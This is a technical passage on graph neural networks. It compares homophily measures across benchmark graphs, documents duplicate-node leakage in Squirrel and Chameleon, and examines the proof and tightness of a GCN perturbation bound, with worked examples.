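The two corrections also differ on real data. For ogbn-products, a graph of products in 47 categories, class homophily is 0.46 and adjusted homophily is 0.79. A likely reason is that class homophily weights every category equally, however few products it contains.

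### Total variation of the labels

Total variation measures how far each node's label is from the average label of its neighbours. Tenorio and colleagues represent the labels as a matrix Y with one row per node and one column per class. Each row has a 1 in the column of the node's class and 0 elsewhere. They add up the absolute differences between Y and its neighbourhood average and divide by the number of classes. Their published values are small enough that they must also have divided by the number of nodes.

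With the averaging matrix S and C classes, total variation is 2/C times the average of 1 − h over the nodes, where h is the share of a node and its neighbours that belongs to the node's class. For each node, averaging gives h in that class's column instead of 1 and a total of 1 − h in the other columns instead of 0, so the node's difference is 2(1 − h). In the five-paper graph, total variation is 0.12.

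This means that total variation falls as the number of classes rises, even if neighbours agree no more often. At h = 0.5 for every node, it is 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten. Tenorio and colleagues scale the matrix by both nodes' degrees, as Kipf and Welling did, so their values follow this formula only roughly:

| Graph | Edge homophily | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.12 |
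| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Actor | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Texas | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Air traffic, USA | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Air traffic, Brazil | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Air traffic, Europe | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Total variation separates the citation graphs from the others, but it puts the US airports graph close to Texas, even though the airports graph has far higher edge homophily. This may be because many of its edges join well-connected airports of the same class. Edge homophily gives those airports more weight, whereas total variation comes closer to counting every airport equally.

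### Which properties each measure has

Platonov and colleagues proposed five properties for a good homophily measure and proved which measures have them:

| Property | Edge | Node | Class | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top score for every perfectly homophilic graph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same bottom score for every perfectly heterophilic graph, and for no other | yes | yes | no | no |
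| Same score for all large, randomly wired graphs | no | no | no | yes |
| No change when an unused class is added | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rises with each added same-class edge and falls with each cross-class edge | yes | no | no | only at high values |

They recommend adjusted homophily because it is the only measure that gives randomly wired graphs the same score regardless of their classes. Values from different graphs are not comparable without that property.

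Adjusted homophily has no fixed minimum, which makes negative values hard to compare across graphs. If every edge crossed classes, it would be −B/(1 − B), which is about −0.38 for Texas and −0.10 for roman-empire. Roman-empire's score of −0.05 is therefore about halfway to its minimum, even though it looks negligible beside Texas's −0.29. *SGS-GNN* (2025) gives the lowest possible value as −1/3, which is the minimum for four equal classes, but with two equal classes the minimum is −1.

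Adding an edge between classes can raise adjusted homophily. A graph with ten edges between two classes and one edge inside one of them has an adjusted homophily of −0.83. Adding an edge between a node of a third class and a node of a fourth raises it to −0.60, because the extra classes lower the baseline, B, by more than the edge lowers the share of same-class edges. Platonov and colleagues proved that this can't happen when adjusted homophily is above B/(1 + B), which is always less than 0.5.

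Earlier work left open whether a better measure exists. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) proposes one called unbiased homophily. On this measure, PubMed scores 0.77 and coauthor-cs, a graph of researchers in 15 fields, scores 0.96, although their edge homophily is almost the same (0.80 and 0.81). The gap is smaller under adjusted homophily, where PubMed scores 0.69 and coauthor-cs 0.78.

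### Why papers disagree about the same graph

The edge homophily of Texas is 0.06 in most recent papers, 0.11 in *2-hop Neighbor Class Similarity (2NCS)* (2022) and 0.41 in *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Self-loops can explain all three values. Texas has 279 distinct links between different pages, and 17 of them join pages of the same class, so its edge homophily without self-loops is 17/279 = 0.06.

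The original data also appear to contain 16 pages that link to themselves. *SGS-GNN* lists 574 edges for Texas, which equals 2 × 279 + 16, the total expected if its data store each link in both directions and each self-loop once. A self-loop always joins a node to its own class, so including these 16 gives 33/295 = 0.11. The value of 0.41 fits a graph in which all 183 pages have a self-loop, as they do inside a GCN. Such a graph with 309 directed links, 19 of them within a class, gives (19 + 183)/(309 + 183) = 0.41.

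The 309 directed links exceed the 279 distinct ones because a pair of pages that link to each other counts twice. For the same reason, Cora has 5,429 citations in some papers and 5,278 in others. Counting mutual links twice usually changes homophily very little. For Chameleon, *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) lists 36,101 edges and an edge homophily of 0.234, while Tenorio and colleagues found 0.230.

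Some published homophily values are wrong. *p-Laplacian Based Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that code by Chien and colleagues calculated homophily with integer division, which made the scores too low. If the division drops the remainder, a node with two of its three neighbours in its own class scores 0 instead of 0.67.

For Cornell, *Representation Learning on Heterophilic Graph with Directional Neighborhood Attention* reports edge homophily of 0.30, while Maji and colleagues report 0.12, although both count 277 edges. Self-loops can't explain the difference. The two versions may have different class labels, or one calculation may be wrong.

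### What one average hides

A graph's average homophily can combine very different neighbourhoods. In the questions graph, the published values imply that about 91% of active users' links lead to other active users, while only about 11% of the remaining users' links stay within their class. The overall figure of 0.84 is fairly close to the value for active users but far from the value for the rest. Platonov and colleagues cite Suresh and colleagues, who found that homophily varies across a graph and that graph neural networks predict better where it is high.

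A gap between edge and node homophily is one sign of this variation. For wiki, a large graph of Wikipedia pages, edge homophily is 0.38 and node homophily is 0.28, so pages with many links have a larger share of same-class neighbours than pages with few. A table of the links between every pair of classes gives more detail. *Differentiable Cluster Graph Neural Network* (2024) finds that most entries for two different classes are below 0.1 in such tables for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. In heterophilic graphs, those entries are often at least as high as the same-class ones.

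In *What Is Missing In Homophily?*, Zheng, Luan and Chen (2024) separate label homophily from two other properties. One of these, structural homophily, is high if nodes of the same class have similar mixes of neighbours. If every node in a class has the same mix, with half of its neighbours in that class, label homophily is 0.5 for the class and structural homophily is 1. If half of the nodes have only same-class neighbours and the other half have no same-class neighbours, label homophily is still 0.5 but structural homophily is 0. A network could learn one neighbourhood pattern for the whole class only in the first case.

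Feature homophily is the extent to which linked nodes influence each other's features. Simply comparing the features of linked nodes would not isolate it, because nodes of the same class tend to have similar features anyway. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that each node starts with features that depend only on its class, and that these then spread along the edges:

X = (I − (f/ρ)A)⁻¹ X₀

Here X₀ holds the starting features, ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix A, and f is the feature homophily, between −1 and 1. At f = 0.5, two linked nodes from different classes with starting values of 1 and 0 have observed values of 1.33 and 0.67, so the link has made them more alike. At f = −0.5, the observed values are 1.33 and −0.67. The labels differ in both cases, so features can be homophilic when labels are not.

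The starting features are unknown in real data, so Zheng and colleagues estimate f by choosing the value that makes the recovered starting features most similar within each class. This works only if nodes in the same class started out similar. On 31 real datasets, a measure that combines all three kinds of homophily matched the accuracy of graph neural networks more closely than 17 existing measures did.

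Label homophily also leaves out how well the features predict the classes. Tenorio and colleagues built graphs that link nodes with similar features. In these graphs, edge homophily was 0.56 for Texas, compared with 0.06 in its hyperlink graph, and 0.40 for Cora, about half that of its citation graph. Texas pages with similar words are therefore much more likely to share a class than pages that link to each other, which helps explain why the MLP beat averaging there by almost 30 points.

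### Duplicate articles and tiny classes

Squirrel and Chameleon contain many duplicate articles, a fault that no homophily measure detects. Platonov and colleagues reported in 2023 that groups of articles had identical monthly traffic and identical links. One group in Chameleon has 92 articles, all with monthly traffic of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Such duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. Because copies appear in both the training and test sets, a model can find a test article's class by matching its links to those of a training article.

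GraphSAGE, a network that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average, classified 74.9% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46.2% of its other articles. Platonov and colleagues then removed the duplicates and retrained several models, including GloGNN, FSGNN and FAGCN, which are designed for heterophilic graphs.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
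|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 39.1% | 39.5% | 50.2% | 40.9% |
| GloGNN | 61.2% | 35.1% | 70.0% | 25.9% |
| FSGNN | 68.9% | 35.9% | 77.9% | 40.6% |
| FAGCN | 47.6% | 41.1% | 64.2% | 41.9% |

Filtering also shrinks the training set, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to that rather than the leak. But on Squirrel, FSGNN lost 33 points and the GCN lost none, and a smaller training set alone is unlikely to explain that difference. The new ranking is also uncertain, because only 890 articles remain in Chameleon and the GCN's accuracy there varies by about 4 points between data splits, more than the gap between it and FAGCN.

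Adjusted homophily is the same to two decimals before and after filtering, at 0.01 for Squirrel and 0.03 for Chameleon. The apparent benefit of using the graph changes much more. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* reports that a GCN beat an MLP by 13 points on the original Squirrel but trailed it by 1 point on the filtered version.

*Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) had already warned that many nodes in these two graphs share the same neighbours, and that classes based on traffic rankings are artificial. Each graph also circulates in two versions with different edges.

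The university graphs are too small for fine comparisons. A test set with 20% of the pages in Texas would have about 37 pages, so each one would change accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. One of the five classes in Texas has a single page, so a model can't both learn that class and be tested on it. The largest class has 101 of the 183 pages, so always predicting it would be right 55% of the time, which is better than the 51.5% that NT and colleagues reported for SGC.

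### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Platonov and colleagues designed their five newer graphs to avoid these problems. In roman-empire, each node is a word in Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire, and its class is its grammatical role. Edges join consecutive words and words that depend on each other grammatically. Only 5% of edges join words with the same role, but a neighbour's role still gives some information about a word's own. This property is called label informativeness.

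The faulty graphs remain in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) uses the original Chameleon and Squirrel for its main comparison and reports results for the filtered versions separately. On the filtered graphs, a GCN scored about 35% on both, and the best of the established methods scored 44% on Chameleon and 41% on Squirrel.

Raw homophily is still common. *Graph Neural Diffusion via Generalized Opinion Dynamics* (2025) uses it to classify graphs and counts amazon-ratings, at 0.38, as heterophilic. Manir and Oates (2026), in *ASEHybrid*, use adjusted homophily instead. The cutoff matters too. *SGS-GNN* calls every graph with an adjusted homophily of 0.5 or less heterophilic, which would include the GitHub network, even though its edges connect nodes of the same class well more often than chance would predict.

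The choice of features can change results even when homophily stays fixed. Maji and colleagues rebuilt roman-empire with the same graph and labels, but replaced its word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, with vectors that reflect the surrounding sentence. A graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, gained 13.7 points, while GCN-sep, a GCN that keeps each node's own vector separate, gained only 2.4. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, but the gaps between them depended on the features. Luan, Lu and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, report that gaps can also be misleading because researchers often fail to tune the models they compare.

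When nodes can have several labels, homophily can be defined in more than one way. *Heterophilic Methods on Multi-Label Graphs* (Turcan, 2026) divides the number of labels two connected nodes share by the number of distinct labels they have between them, then averages this over the edges. The result ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across five real graphs. Where it was low, six networks designed for heterophily rarely beat an MLP or a simple method that used only the graph. On artificial graphs, the networks' scores rose with homophily, but the number of neighbours per node also fell from about 1,500 to 32 over the full range of graphs, so homophily may not be the only cause.

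## What does the perturbation bound say, and how is it proved?

The perturbation bound limits how far a GCN's output can be from the output the same network would give on idealised data, where no edge crosses classes and all nodes in a class have the same features. Tenorio and colleagues proved the bound for two layers, and Azizpour and colleagues extended it to any number of layers. Both versions of the bound grow with the noise in the features, the number of cross-class edges and the size of the weights.

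### The idealised graph and features

The idealised graph A* is the original graph A without its cross-class edges, so the difference Δ = A − A* contains only those edges. The idealised features X* replace each node's features with the mean of its class. The feature noise α is the largest distance between any node's features and the mean of its class. Building A* and X* requires the true class of every node, so they are useful for analysing a network's errors but not for making predictions.

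For example, take four nodes in a row, joined by the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Nodes 1 and 2 are red, and nodes 3 and 4 are blue. Each node has one feature. The network is a two-layer GCN with all weights equal to 1 and no nonlinearity, so it averages the features twice.

| Node | Class | Feature | After one layer | Actual output | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1 |
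| 2 | red | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 3 | blue | −0.9 | −0.40 | −0.34 | −1 |
| 4 | blue | −1.1 | −1.00 | −0.70 | −1 |

The class means are 1 and −1, so X* is (1, 1, −1, −1). The feature noise is 0.2, the distance of nodes 1 and 2 from their class mean. The only cross-class edge is 2–3, so A* keeps edges 1–2 and 3–4. Δ has two ones, one for each direction of 2–3.

Tenorio and colleagues call the labels recoverable from a matrix if all nodes in a class have the same row and nodes in different classes have different rows. Anyone who knows which row belongs to which class can then read off every label. In the example, the labels are recoverable from X* but not from the original features, because nodes 1 and 2 are in the same class but have different features. In general, the labels are recoverable from X* whenever no two classes have the same mean.

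### The inequality

Let Z be the output of a two-layer GCN on the real data, and let Z* be its output with the same weights on the idealised data. Tenorio and colleagues assume that the labels are recoverable from X* and that the nonlinearities never increase the distance between two inputs, which is true of the ReLU and the softmax. Their Theorem 1 then states that

‖Z* − Z‖ ≤ ρ₁ρ₂ (α√N + 2(1 + √N) ‖Δ‖ ‖X‖)

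Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, N is the number of nodes, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the spectral norms of the two weight matrices. According to the theorem, the labels are also recoverable from Z*, but this fails if the weights or nonlinearities map two class means to the same point.

In the example, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are 1, √N is 2, ‖Δ‖ is √2 and ‖X‖ is 2.02. The feature term is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the edge term is 2 × 3 × 1.41 × 2.02 = 17.2, so the bound is 17.6. The true distance between the outputs is 1.04. Removing edge 2–3 makes the actual output exactly (1, 1, −1, −1) and the distance 0.

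Every prediction can be correct even when the distance is positive. In the example, all four outputs have the right sign, so a threshold at 0 classifies every node correctly. More generally, suppose the ideal outputs of any two classes are at least g apart. A node can be nearer to another class's ideal output than to its own only if its error is at least g/2, so a total distance of E allows at most (2E/g)² such nodes. In the example, g is 2, so the true distance of 1.04 allows at most one mistake, while the bound of 17.6 would allow 309, far more than the number of nodes.

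### What each factor measures

The feature term is α√N because the Frobenius norm adds up errors over all nodes. Dividing both sides of the inequality by √N gives the root-mean-square error per node, and the feature term becomes α. Since α is a maximum, one node with very unusual features can determine its value for the whole graph.

The size of Δ is the square root of the number of ones in it, so four times as many cross-class edges double the edge term. This term depends on the number of cross-class edges, while edge homophily depends on their share of all edges, so a graph can improve on one measure and worsen on the other. When Tenorio and colleagues linked each page in Cornell to the three pages with the most similar local link patterns, edge homophily rose from 0.12 to 0.48. But the new graph had more links in total, and ‖Δ‖/N worsened slightly, rising from 0.088 to 0.092. For Actor,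 the same procedure lowered homophily slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21, but improved ‖Δ‖/N, which fell from 0.020 to 0.018.

The factor ‖X‖ depends on the overall size of the features, not just the differences between nodes. Adding 10 to every feature in the example would shift the actual and ideal outputs equally, so the true distance would stay at 1.04, but the bound would rise to about 171.

The product ρ₁ρ₂ limits how much the two weight matrices together can magnify a difference in their input. Tenorio and colleagues note that common training techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, can keep this product small.

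The inequality does not show that averaging helps. NT and Maehara had pointed out that noise in the features can change an MLP's output by at most ρ₁ρ₂ times the size of the noise. With X* as the true features, that limit is at most ρ₁ρ₂α√N, which is the feature term. The GCN's bound is therefore the MLP's bound plus a penalty for cross-class edges, and even on a graph with no such edges it is no lower than the MLP's. In the example, an MLP with weights of 1 would return the original features, at a distance of 0.32 from the ideal output, compared with 1.04 for the GCN with edge 2–3 and 0 without it.

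### The proof, step by step

The first step is to show that averaging on the idealised graph leaves X* unchanged. Let S* be the averaging matrix of A*. Each of its rows averages over a node and its same-class neighbours, all of which have the same row in X*, so S*X* = X*. Multiplying by W₁ and applying σ₁ gives identical results for identical rows, so the second averaging has no effect either. The ideal output is therefore

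Z* = σ₂(σ₁(X*W₁)W₂)

This is an MLP applied to the class means.

The second step separates the two sources of error. Tenorio and colleagues introduce an intermediate output Z̃, which the network would give with the real features on the idealised graph. By the triangle inequality,

‖Z* − Z‖ ≤ ‖Z* − Z̃‖ + ‖Z̃ − Z‖

The outputs Z* and Z̃ use the same graph but different features, while Z̃ and Z use the same features but different graphs.

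#### The feature part

Working backwards from the output, σ₂ cannot increase the difference between Z* and Z̃, and W₂ can multiply it by at most ρ₂. The same argument applies to σ₁ and W₁. The proof also treats averaging as unable to increase a Frobenius norm, which is not true of every graph. What remains is

‖Z* − Z̃‖ ≤ ρ₁ρ₂ ‖S*(X* − X)‖

Each row of S*(X* − X) is an average of several nodes' deviations from their class mean. Each deviation has length at most α, so their average does too. The matrix has N rows, so its Frobenius norm is at most α√N.

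This argument allows for the worst case, in which all the deviations in a neighbourhood point in the same direction. In the example, nodes 1 and 2 deviate by 0.2 and −0.2, and nodes 3 and 4 by 0.1 and −0.1, so the deviations cancel and one round of averaging within each pair restores the class means. The feature part is 0, compared with a limit of 0.4.

#### The edge part

For the edge part, let H̃ = σ₁(S*XW₁) be the first layer's output on the idealised graph and H = σ₁(SXW₁) its output on the real one. Before the final weights, the second layer computes S*H̃ in one case and SH in the other. Their difference has two parts:

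S*H̃ − SH = (S* − S)H̃ + S(H̃ − H)

The first part is the error the second layer adds by averaging over the wrong neighbours. The second part is the first layer's error, which the second layer passes on. In the example, the first part is (0, 0.67, −0.67, 0) and affects only the two ends of the cross-class edge. The second part is (0.32, 0.01, 0.01, −0.30) and falls almost entirely on nodes 1 and 4, which have no cross-class neighbours but are each next to a node that does.

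Each part has a size of at most ρ₁‖S* − S‖ ‖X‖. For the first, the reason is that H̃ can be at most ρ₁ times as large as X. For the second, the difference between H̃ and H comes only from replacing S* with S in the first layer. Adding the two and including the final weights gives

‖Z̃ − Z‖ ≤ 2ρ₁ρ₂ ‖S* − S‖ ‖X‖

The 2 is there because both layers average over the wrong graph.

The last step relates the change in the averaging matrix to the number of cross-class edges. A cross-class edge adds a node from the other class to the average and, by raising the degree, reduces the weight on the nodes already in it. Without edge 2–3, node 2's average puts weight 1/2 on itself and 1/2 on node 1. With the edge, it puts 1/3 on each of nodes 1, 2 and 3. Node 3 therefore gains 1/3, and the two red nodes, 1 and 2, lose 1/6 each.

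To separate these effects, let D̂ hold each node's degree plus one in the real graph, and D̂* the same numbers in the idealised graph. Then

S* − S = D̂⁻¹(D̂ − D̂*)S* − D̂⁻¹Δ

The last term is the weight that the cross-class neighbours gain, and the other term is the weight that the remaining nodes lose. Tenorio and colleagues simplify the result by dropping the division by D̂, which can only raise the bound. The size of the last term is then at most ‖Δ‖.

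The size of the other term depends on D̂ − D̂*, which holds the number of cross-class neighbours of each node, or 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the example. A node with r cross-class neighbours adds r² to the squared size of this matrix but only r to that of Δ. Since r is less than N, the size of D̂ − D̂* is at most √N ‖Δ‖. Together, the two terms give

‖S* − S‖ ≤ (1 + √N) ‖Δ‖

In the example, the left side is 0.58 and the right side is 4.24. Substituting this limit into the edge part and adding the feature part completes the proof.

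### A version for any number of layers

Azizpour and colleagues wanted to know when a node feature helps a graph neural network, so they needed a bound that depends on how each feature is distributed over the graph. Their theorem covers a GCN with L layers. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most ω, and each nonlinearity can multiply distances by at most τ, which is 1 for the ReLU. The bound is

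‖Z* − Z‖ ≤ (τω)ᴸ [(L − 1)(1 + √N) ‖Δ‖ ‖X‖ + P]

The first term is the edge term from before, but it now covers only the layers after the first. With two layers it is half as large. The pairwise term P replaces the feature noise and also includes the first layer's edge error:

P = Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j |Y_ic Y_jc/p_c − A_ij/(d_i + 1)| · ‖X_i − X_j‖

Here i and j run over all nodes and c over all classes. Y_ic is 1 if node i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, p_c is the number of nodes in class c, d_i is the degree of node i, and X_i is its row of features.

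P comes from the difference between two weighted averages. The ideal features of node i are its class mean, which gives each member of the class a weight of 1/p_c. The GCN gives each neighbour a weight of 1/(d_i + 1). Both sets of weights sum to 1, so subtracting X_i from every node's features doesn't change the difference between the averages. Each node j then contributes the difference between its two weights times its feature distance from node i.

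For node 2 in the example, the ideal weights are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the GCN's are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Node 1 has a weight gap of 1/6 and a feature distance of 0.4, so it contributes 0.07. Node 3 has a gap of 1/3 and a distance of 1.7, so it contributes 0.57. The total, 0.63, is exactly node 2's error after the first layer, which outputs 0.37 instead of 1.

The published formula for P gives a larger value than this derivation requires, because its sum over classes counts each edge once for every class, although node i belongs to only one. In the example, the published formula gives P = 2.9 and a total bound of 8.6 + 2.9 = 11.5, compared with 17.6 from the two-layer theorem. If each pair counts only once, as in an earlier line of the proof, P is 1.2 and the bound is 9.8.

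Counting each pair once also lets the bound reflect how averaging over the graph reduces noise. Without edge 2–3, each node's average covers exactly its own class, so every weight gap is 0 and the bound is 0. The true distance is also 0, but the two-layer theorem still gives 0.4.

### How class, edge and feature distance interact

The weight gap depends on whether two nodes share a class and whether an edge joins them. In Cora, a field has 387 papers on average, and a typical paper has about four citation links. For such a paper, the gaps are:

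| The other paper | Ideal weight | GCN's weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same field, linked | 0.003 | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| Same field, not linked | 0.003 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Different field, linked | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Different field, not linked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A link within a field therefore has nearly the same gap as a link across fields. The bound favours the link within a field only if the two papers have more similar features. Unlinked papers in the same field have tiny gaps, but there are over 380 of them, so together they add about as much as the average feature distance within the field.

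Azizpour and colleagues draw two conclusions from P. One is that a feature can separate the classes well and still harm a GCN. If a feature has very different values in two classes, every edge between those classes has a large feature distance and adds more to the bound. An MLP ignores the edges, so it would benefit from the same feature.

Their other conclusion is that a sufficiently homophilic graph can keep the error low even if the features are unrelated to the classes. This requires edges between most pairs of nodes in the same class, as well as few edges between classes. A paper in Cora would need hundreds of links within its field, so P provides little support for the claim on sparse graphs.

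Azizpour and colleagues judge a feature by shuffling its values among the nodes and measuring the change in accuracy. The pairwise term also explains this test, because shuffling leaves the edges and classes unchanged but makes nodes in the same class as different, on average, as any other pair. In the example, the feature distances within the classes are 0.4 and 0.2 before shuffling. After a random shuffle, the root-mean-square distance between any two nodes is 1.65.

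### What changes for GINs and TAGCNs

Azizpour and colleagues prove similar bounds for simplified versions of two other networks. The first is the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) introduced to distinguish graphs with different structures. In each layer, the original GIN multiplies a node's own vector by 1 + ε, adds the sum of its neighbours' vectors and passes the result to an MLP. It uses a sum because an average can't distinguish a node with two identical neighbours from one with three.

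Azizpour and colleagues analyse a layer that averages instead of summing, and has one weight matrix in place of the MLP:

Z⁽ˡ⁾ = σ((εI + S) Z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

The bound has the same form as for a GCN, except that the whole expression is multiplied by (1 + ε)ᴸ⁻¹ and the ideal weight 1/p_c inside P becomes (1 + ε)/p_c. As ε grows, a node's own features count for more in the output, so variation within a class adds more to the bound. At ε = 0 the layer is an ordinary GCN layer.

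The topology adaptive graph convolutional network (TAGCN) combines information from several distances in each layer. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Topology Adaptive Graph Convolutional Networks*, used powers of the normalised adjacency matrix up to some maximum K. The kth power carries information along paths of k edges, and each power has its own learned coefficients. In their experiments on three datasets, a maximum of two steps worked best. The version that Azizpour and colleagues analyse gives all distances the same weight matrix:

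Z⁽ˡ⁾ = σ((I + S + S² + … + Sᴷ) Z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

Its bound is

(τω)ᴸ (K + 1)ᴸ⁻¹ [½K(K + 1)L(1 + √N) ‖Δ‖ ‖X‖ + P_K]

P_K is the sum of K times the pairwise term P and the feature distances within each class, weighted by 1/p_c. The factor ½K(K + 1) counts the opportunities for a cross-class edge to cause an error. Averaging k times uses the wrong graph k times, so summing over k from 1 to K gives 1 + 2 + … + K = ½K(K + 1), which is 3 when K = 2.

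The larger bounds don't necessarily mean worse predictions, because these networks also have larger outputs. In the example, with two layers and all weights equal to 1, the results are:

| Network | Distance between the classes' ideal outputs | True distance from ideal | Bound | True distance as a share of class distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2 | 1.04 | 11.5 | 0.52 |
| GIN, ε = 1 | 8 | 2.91 | 24.1 | 0.36 |
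| TAGCN, K = 2 | 18 | 8.80 | 173.6 | 0.49 |

The GIN's bound is twice the GCN's, but its error is smaller relative to the distance between the classes, because the extra weight on a node's own features limits the effect of edge 2–3. The TAGCN's relative error is also slightly below the GCN's, although its bound is 15 times as large.

Azizpour and colleagues conclude from their bound that TAGCNs depend more on homophily than GCNs do. This conclusion applies to the version of the TAGCN that weights all distances equally. The TAGCN of Du and colleagues can learn smaller coefficients for distances at which the classes mix. Azizpour and colleagues also give a separate bound, intended for heterophilic labels, in which each distance has its own weight.

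## Does the proof hold, and how close is the bound to the true error?

The two-layer bound is true for unweighted graphs, although one step of its published proof is wrong. It is also very loose. For any graph with a cross-class edge, the bound is larger than a limit that does not depend on the graph. The derivations below are original unless a source is cited.

### A step that fails when degrees differ

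Tenorio and colleagues treat averaging as unable to increase a Frobenius norm, because each row of S sums to 1. This guarantees that no average exceeds the largest value that goes into it. But the Frobenius norm can still increase, because it adds up errors over all nodes and averaging can copy one node's error to many others.

In a star graph, one hub links to 100 leaves that have no other links. If the hub starts with an error of 1 and the leaves with none, averaging each leaf with the hub leaves all 100 with an error of 1/2 after one round. The Euclidean norm of those 100 errors is √(100/4) = 5, so the spectral norm of S is at least 5, not 1.

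The step is valid if all nodes have the same degree, or if the matrix is Kipf and Welling's version, whose spectral norm is 1 on every graph. But the rows of that version don't generally sum to 1, so averaging would change the ideal features X*, and the first step of the proof holds only if they stay the same. Manir and Oates bound how much edge changes can alter Kipf and Welling's matrix, and they explicitly assume a limited ratio between the largest and smallest degrees. In the star that ratio is about 50, counting self-loops.

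### Repairing the proof

The repair assumes an unweighted graph and a first nonlinearity that maps zero to zero, as ReLU does. The last layer can still use a softmax, because the proof requires only that that layer's nonlinearity not increase distances.

The feature part needs only a different order of steps, with no new limit. After one averaging on the idealised graph, each node is at most α from its class mean. The first weight matrix and nonlinearity turn this into an error of at most ρ₁α, and the second averaging keeps it within ρ₁α because it mixes errors that are all within that limit. Each node's final error is then at most ρ₁ρ₂α, and combining the errors of N nodes gives ρ₁ρ₂α√N, as published.

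For the edge part, the change in S has an exact formula. Let a node have m cross-class edges, and let d and d* be its degrees, counting the self-loop, before and after their removal, so d = d* + m. Its row in S* has d* entries of 1/d*, and its row in S has d entries of 1/d. The d* entries that both rows share differ by 1/d* − 1/d = m/(dd*), and the m cross-class entries differ by 1/d. The sum of the squared differences is

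d*(m/(dd*))² + m/d² = m/(dd*)

Adding this up over all nodes gives

‖S* − S‖² = Σ m/(dd*)

A cross-class edge therefore changes the average most at nodes with few other neighbours. It contributes 1/2 at a node with no other neighbour, but only 1/132 at a node with ten same-class neighbours.

If m is at least 1, then d is at least 2 and d* is at least 1, so a node contributes at most m/2 to ‖S* − S‖². The sum of m over all nodes is ‖Δ‖², so ‖S* − S‖ is at most ‖Δ‖/√2. The bound in the published proof is (1 + √N)‖Δ‖, which is 75 times as large for Cora.

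Some of that gain disappears once the proof allows for the spectral norm of S, written ‖S‖₂ here. Let R be the length of the longest row of X. Averaging cannot produce a row longer than R, so the first layer's output on the idealised graph has a size of at most ρ₁R√N. The two sources of edge error, the wrong neighbours in the second layer and the error passed on from the first, then add up to

‖Z̃ − Z‖ ≤ ρ₁ρ₂ ‖S* − S‖ (R√N + ‖S‖₂ ‖X‖)

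Since R is at most ‖X‖ and ‖S‖₂ is at most √N, the right side is at most ρ₁ρ₂√(2N) ‖Δ‖ ‖X‖. The published edge term, 2(1 + √N)ρ₁ρ₂ ‖Δ‖ ‖X‖, is larger, so the theorem still holds. Weighted graphs need a separate argument, because many small cross-class weights at one node can change its average a lot even when ‖Δ‖ is small.

In the four-node path, ‖S* − S‖ is √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.58, R is 1.2 and ‖S‖₂ is 1.01, so the edge part is at most 2.57. Adding the feature part of 0.4 gives about 3.0 for the sharper form. The theorem gives 17.6, and the true distance is 1.04.

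### A limit that ignores the graph

Before the last nonlinearity, each node's output has length at most ρ₁ρ₂R on any graph. Two outputs for the same node can therefore differ by at most 2ρ₁ρ₂R, and the outputs for all N nodes by at most 2ρ₁ρ₂R√N. If all feature rows have the same length, R√N equals ‖X‖, so the limit for all N nodes is 2ρ₁ρ₂‖X‖, even if every edge in the graph is wrong.

With a single cross-class edge, ‖Δ‖ is √2 and the published edge term is about 2.8(1 + √N)ρ₁ρ₂‖X‖. This already exceeds the limit for any features, because ‖X‖ is at least R. When the rows of X have equal length, the edge term is (1 + √N)‖Δ‖ times the limit. For Cora, √N is about 52 and ‖Δ‖ about 45, so the bound is roughly 2,400 times the limit, which can be calculated without any information about the edges.

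*On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (Gany, Landrier and colleagues, 2026) recommends making this comparison for every such bound. It calls a bound informative only if it is smaller than a limit that holds for any change to the graph. The paper's own bound for single-head graph attention networks fails this test after one edge is added or removed, for much the same reason as here. The bound assumes the largest possible change in every affected node's weights, regardless of how much weight the added or removed neighbour receives.

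The repaired bound is better, but still too loose for a graph like Cora. With rows of equal length, it can be below 2ρ₁ρ₂‖X‖ only if ‖S* − S‖ is less than 1. A cross-class edge between two papers adds 1/20 to ‖S* − S‖² at each end if each paper has four links and the other three stay within its field. Ten such edges are enough to reach 1, and Cora has about a thousand cross-class edges.

### More than two layers

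Azizpour and colleagues' version for L layers passes errors through S up to L − 1 times, and each pass could multiply their size by ‖S‖₂. Gany and colleagues prove that the spectral norm of an averaging matrix like S is at most the square root of the largest degree, counting the self-loop. Cora's largest degree is 168 before adding the self-loop, so each pass can multiply the size of the errors by at most √169 = 13.

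The inequality holds for most graphs because the published edge term alone exceeds the error limit that does not depend on the graph. This happens with at least three layers and one cross-class edge, or two layers and two such edges. If no edge crosses classes, the edge term is zero and only the pairwise term P remains. Whether P is always large enough to cover the errors that hubs spread is an open question.

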